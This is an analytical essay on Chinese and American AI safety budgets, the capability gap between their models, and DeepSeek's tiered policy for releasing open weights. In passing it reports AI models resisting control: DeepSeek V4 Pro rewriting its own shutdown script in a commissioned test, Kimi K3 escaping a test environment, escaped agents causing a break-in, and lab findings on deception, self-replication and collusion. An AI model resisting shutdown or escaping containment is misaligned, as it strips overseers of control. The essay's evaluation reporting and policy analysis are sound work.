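China's testing money therefore probably goes to CnAISDA's members rather than the network, which would fit the division of labour Triolo described. The Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy have all evaluated models for safety, and all had their own funding and staff before CnAISDA existed. There is no public breakdown of what they spend on frontier risks. Some of their tests check whether models help with dangerous chemicals, while others check for answers that harm China's image. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the work sometimes unclear.

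A fair comparison of Chinese and American testing would need the number of people in each country who test models for frontier risks, which neither government publishes. China does spend money on testing, although there is no CnAISDA budget to compare with America's $10 million. Adding up the full budgets of CnAISDA's members would overstate that spending, because the Shanghai laboratory also develops AI and Tsinghua is an entire university.

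The view that control is a lasting interest predicts that Chinese institutes will grow and Western ones will stagnate. Funding evidence so far gives this view only modest support. The American center did stagnate in 2026, but China's gains are mostly in technical work, with no sign of new powers.

### The next budget decisions

Washington's decision comes first, because the stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December. Congress has still not settled the 2027 figures, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Another stopgap would normally leave the center at about its present funding. That would be weak evidence about AI policy, because Congress often extends old budgets when it can't agree on new ones.

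In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the White House requested. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill also provides for a possible study of whether the center should become a separate agency with more authority (House Science Committee, 2026).

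An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. But the next president would find it harder to close or rename a center established in law, so passing the bill would be a better sign that the center will last than one generous budget. If Congress passed it, provided at least $27 million and got the reports published again, the US would be undoing its side of the reversal. The same money without the reports would show that the US government wanted to know what frontier models can do but not to publish what it found. A cut below $10 million would suggest that the retreat was continuing, unless the work had moved to the NSA.

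Britain's next government-wide spending review is due in 2027. A real-terms cut to the AI Security Institute's budget would be a clearer sign of retreat than its change of name was, especially if other science spending rose. An increase would narrow the gap with China only if it paid for frontier testing. If the money went to police work on AI-enabled fraud, for example, the institute would grow without learning much more about loss of control.

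China's government presents its annual budget to the National People's Congress in March, and ministries publish their own afterwards, usually in too little detail to show spending on AI testing. A separate budget and permanent staff for CnAISDA would support the view that China's commitment will last. Money for the Shanghai laboratory to test other companies' models would be stronger evidence, if the laboratory also had the right to see those models before release. The strongest evidence would be continued funding of this kind through another weak year for the Chinese economy, when the cyclical account predicts that officials would relax their efforts on AI safety.

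## China's stance as its models near the frontier

Catching up with the United States would test China's commitment to AI safety, as a weak economy does. A country that is behind has a reason to favor caution, because it gains from anything that slows the leader. It loses that reason once its own models are the best in the world.

The signal is whether Chinese developers and officials hold back the country's most capable models because of frontier risk, and whether this becomes more or less common as the gap with American models narrows. As of early December 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best public American ones. Chinese companies still let anyone download most of their strongest models, but on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that could lead it to withhold a future model's weights.

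### How large is the gap?

The most carefully documented estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The center compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimated a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

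chance that a model solves a task = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. On CAISI's final scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months, but CAISI's figure is probably better. DeepSeek chose its own benchmarks, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance and included private tests, which developers are less likely to have trained their models on. CAISI is part of a government that wants America to appear to be ahead, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

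The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, a category that Chinese companies lead, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then revived the argument in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The commentator scaling01 (2026) showed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the size of the gap depends heavily on the index used. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to short coding and agent tasks, and about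 five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

Both of these backward-looking figures measure how long ago American models first performed as well as K3 does now. A forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, between late December and March, roughly nine to eleven months later. Backward-looking gaps are easier to measure, but a government worried about what its rival can do today needs the forward-looking one.

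The newest figures are less thorough. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it took 93 days to match an American closed model on a new Progress Index. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. In April the best open-weight models were six points behind, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The scale seems to have changed since then, though, because an older Moonshot model scored higher in April than K3.1 Pro does now.

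| Estimate | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese with best American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
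| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Progress Index | About 3 months |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring (Caixin Global, 2026), Bloomberg Intelligence at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3% in October. These figures are hard to interpret because scores bunch together on tests where every good model gets close to full marks. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics contest, but they scored 32% and 71% on difficult hacking challenges.

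Hacking matters most here because outsiders have compared Chinese and American models more closely on it than on any other frontier risk. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of a target, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an American average of 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 ranked third in the world on a general index but was still far behind at one of the most dangerous tasks. The assessment was published in July, after the White House had told CAISI, the American institute, to pause its reports, so the pause evidently allowed exceptions.

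Unreleased models make the true gap between American and Chinese AI harder to measure. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspected in July that American companies were holding back stronger models because of their hacking and weapons-related abilities. If so, China's apparent progress in the summer was partly due to American caution. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Such delays could shrink the true gap next year even if Chinese models don't improve.

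### Three explanations for Chinese caution

One explanation is Singer and Sheehan's cycle, in which confidence brings control. Beijing would then tighten its rules as the gap closed.

A second explanation is that China calls for restraint because it is behind in AI. A country that is behind may want everyone to slow down, and international rules might also limit what the leading country can do with its advantage. If so, China's appeals for global safety rules would fade once its models caught up.

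The last possibility is that officials impose rules when models become able to do serious harm inside China, largely regardless of which country has built the best one. This is close to Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel, and it is the only one of the three possibilities in which Chinese caution would depend little on the race.

If the gap closes, the first and third explanations both predict tighter rules, so tighter rules alone would not distinguish between them. A widening gap would be more informative, because China's models would still be getting more capable in absolute terms while falling further behind.

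| Explanation | If the gap closes | If the gap widens while Chinese models keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence brings control | Rules tighten | Rules loosen |
| Weakness brings calls for restraint | Calls for restraint fade | Calls for restraint grow louder |
| Danger brings rules | Rules tighten | Rules tighten |

China may soon be in the second situation. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

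### Mythos, human control and the slowdown debate

Chinese officials feared Mythos as a foreign weapon. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). This shows that a powerful ministry pays attention to AI's dangers. But the obvious response to an American hacking model is to repair Chinese networks, which would not restrict Chinese developers.

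Mythos may even have strengthened the case for openness in China. Chinese developers argue that defenders can inspect and adapt an open-weight model. Their argument gained support in July, when the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents. The more restricted American models were less useful for the job. But a month later, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which supports the case against openness.

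The timing of China's concern about loss of control is clearer than the reasons for it. The internet regulator's 2024 framework already mentioned the risk. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later tied that principle to human survival, according to The Straits Times. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control, and he has since repeated this to Trump.

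The warnings therefore grew stronger over two years in which Chinese models mostly gained ground, which counts against the weakness explanation. So does the fact that the frameworks and the commentary were written in Chinese for Chinese companies and officials, who have no power to slow OpenAI. Xi's speech is weaker evidence because many foreigners were listening. But the real test of the weakness explanation will come only if China reaches parity, which it has not yet done.

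China was behind, so a slowdown should have helped it. Beijing's dismissal of Dario Amodei's September proposal therefore suggests that weakness was not driving Chinese policy. This evidence is limited, though, because the passages on China that Sheehan and Zhuang blame for the hostile reply might have slowed China more than America. A proposal that slowed both countries equally would be a much fairer test.

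Chinese journalists have discussed the subject more openly than officials have. Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, called model safety urgent and warned that AI systems that help build their successors might improve too fast for people to restrain. The business outlet Yicai, which published Liu's article, had asked in a headline on 25 November whether American talk of models too powerful to release was a warning or marketing. Neither article is evidence of what the leadership thinks. Policymakers commonly believe that AI can be governed, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports. This view allows for strict rules but makes a general slowdown seem unnecessary.

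OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in November on safety grounds, and no leading Chinese developer seems to have announced anything similar. On this point, the American companies now look more cautious than the Chinese ones, regardless of what their governments say.

### What Chinese evaluators have found

Dangers in AI models will lead to rules only if someone in China looks for them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory tested a range of Chinese and American models against it. It covered seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model crosses a "yellow line" and a halt to development or release when it crosses a "red line."

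No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line on manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it on biology and chemistry. A few reasoning models crossed it on deception or self-replication. No model crossed it on cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

The result on cyberattacks now looks outdated. A year later, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-defended one. The tests also differ from the Shanghai laboratory's, so they do not show whether K3 would cross its yellow line. But K3's safeguards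 did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot released the model's weights anyway.

The idea that danger leads to rules is harder to support in biology. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the American think tank CNAS, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. Anyone has been able to download R1 since January 2025. Answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one, and Chinese officials may not have known of the result or thought it important. Still, a government that followed capability closely would have had reason to start testing models' knowledge of virology well before 2026.

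Concordia AI's newest evaluation is the most striking, because DeepSeek commissioned it. It tested whether V4 Pro would let people switch it off. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service, and 12% of the time with them (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). The higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model, because people who download it do not get the filters. Trying to rewrite a script in a test is much less serious than escaping in the real world. But DeepSeek let an outside organisation publish an unflattering result, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have avoided.

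### Open weights and DeepSeek's policy

Chinese companies have kept publishing weights as their models have improved. Moonshot promised K3's weights within 11 days of its launch and posted K3.1 Pro's 12 days after that model's launch. Alibaba has said it plans to release the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, which it ranks second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to NDTV. No Chinese company is known to have withheld a leading model's weights for a stated safety reason.

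DeepSeek's new policy sets a threshold for open-sourcing its models. The company will assess each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it will ask what the model can do, whether the model is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Zhao, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it will repeat the tests with its service filters off. It will then assign the model a tier for each risk.

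| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Approval, plus a documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

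The red lines draw on the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory. That framework has no legal force, so the red lines are a good example of Chinese safety research influencing a major developer before any regulator required it. The framework covers every frontier risk in the Bletchley sense and has nothing to do with political content. Of the year's documents, it is probably the hardest to reconcile with the sceptics' view that Chinese "safety" mostly means censorship.

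But the policy has a weakness. Its tiers compare a new model with what other companies have already released, so a careless rival can loosen them. Suppose DeepSeek had built Kimi K3. On the British and American tests, K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in that area, but worse than the leading American models, so it would have been in L2. Once K3's weights were public, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek would have been only in L1. This is partly reasonable, because a second model of the same ability adds little new danger. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

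The policy should become stricter as DeepSeek catches up, because more of its models will reach L3. This only partly fits the danger explanation, since the trigger is a model's rank against closed models rather than the harm it could do. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the comparison uses closed models that customers can reach online, so a DeepSeek model would reach L3 sooner if American companies kept their best models private.

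Enforcement is entirely internal. The committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts. Liu notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will probably face that conflict soon, because it has reaffirmed that it intends to keep publishing weights and its users expect it to.

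### Safety, profit or secrecy?

If a Chinese company withheld a model, that would be the clearest sign that caution was lasting as Chinese models succeeded, but the company could have several other reasons, the simplest of which is money. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output, against $4 for its earlier K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the more customers will pay for a model, the more a company loses by giving it away. DeepSeek's policy requires separate approvals for its online service and for open weights, so it could keep a model's weights private and still sell access to the model. That would be a sensible precaution, because filters work only on the company's own service, but a company short of revenue would do the same.

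The details of a decision to withhold weights would help show whether the motive was safety or profit. A company acting on safety grounds should be able to name the dangerous ability and the test that revealed it, and an outside evaluator should be able to confirm the result. The company would probably also restrict that ability in the paid version, or publish a version of the weights without it. If it gave no test result and sold the full model to any paying customer, profit would be the better explanation. A later release of the weights would prove little either way. Under DeepSeek's policy, a rival's release could make a model safe enough to publish, but by then the model would also be worth less.

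Military secrecy is another possible motive, which can be tested by checking whether the developer had to make the model safer or only keep it from foreigners. The export limits that Beijing was reportedly considering in July might require only the latter. Moonshot's decision to weaken its newest model's hacking skills is encouraging because a state that wanted to use the model as a weapon would want to keep those skills.

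A model can also be late because its developer lacks chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November but may not appear until 2027, and Moonshot may take 12 months or more between major releases instead of six, according to an EconoTimes summary of another report. The stated cause is American limits on computing. Delays to Chinese models in early 2027 would therefore probably reflect export controls rather than caution.

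So far, the danger explanation fits the behaviour of Chinese companies best. Moonshot and DeepSeek both acted within months of tests that showed their models hacking or resisting control. The danger explanation fits the government less well, because the government introduced no compulsory test for dangerous capabilities in those months. Confidence may explain why officials promised a broad AI law in November, but it does not explain why they left the strongest models open. The weakness explanation fits the evidence from inside China worst, though it could still explain the country's diplomacy.

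DeepSeek's next flagship will be the first real test of its policy. The company has promised to publish a model card, which describes the model and its tests, with each general-purpose release. If the card gave the model's tier for each risk and the test results supporting it, outsiders could check whether DeepSeek had followed its own rules. If a model reached L3 for cyberattacks and DeepSeek didn't offer it for download, even though the company was falling behind its American competitors and needed users, that would be strong evidence that it withheld the model because of the danger.
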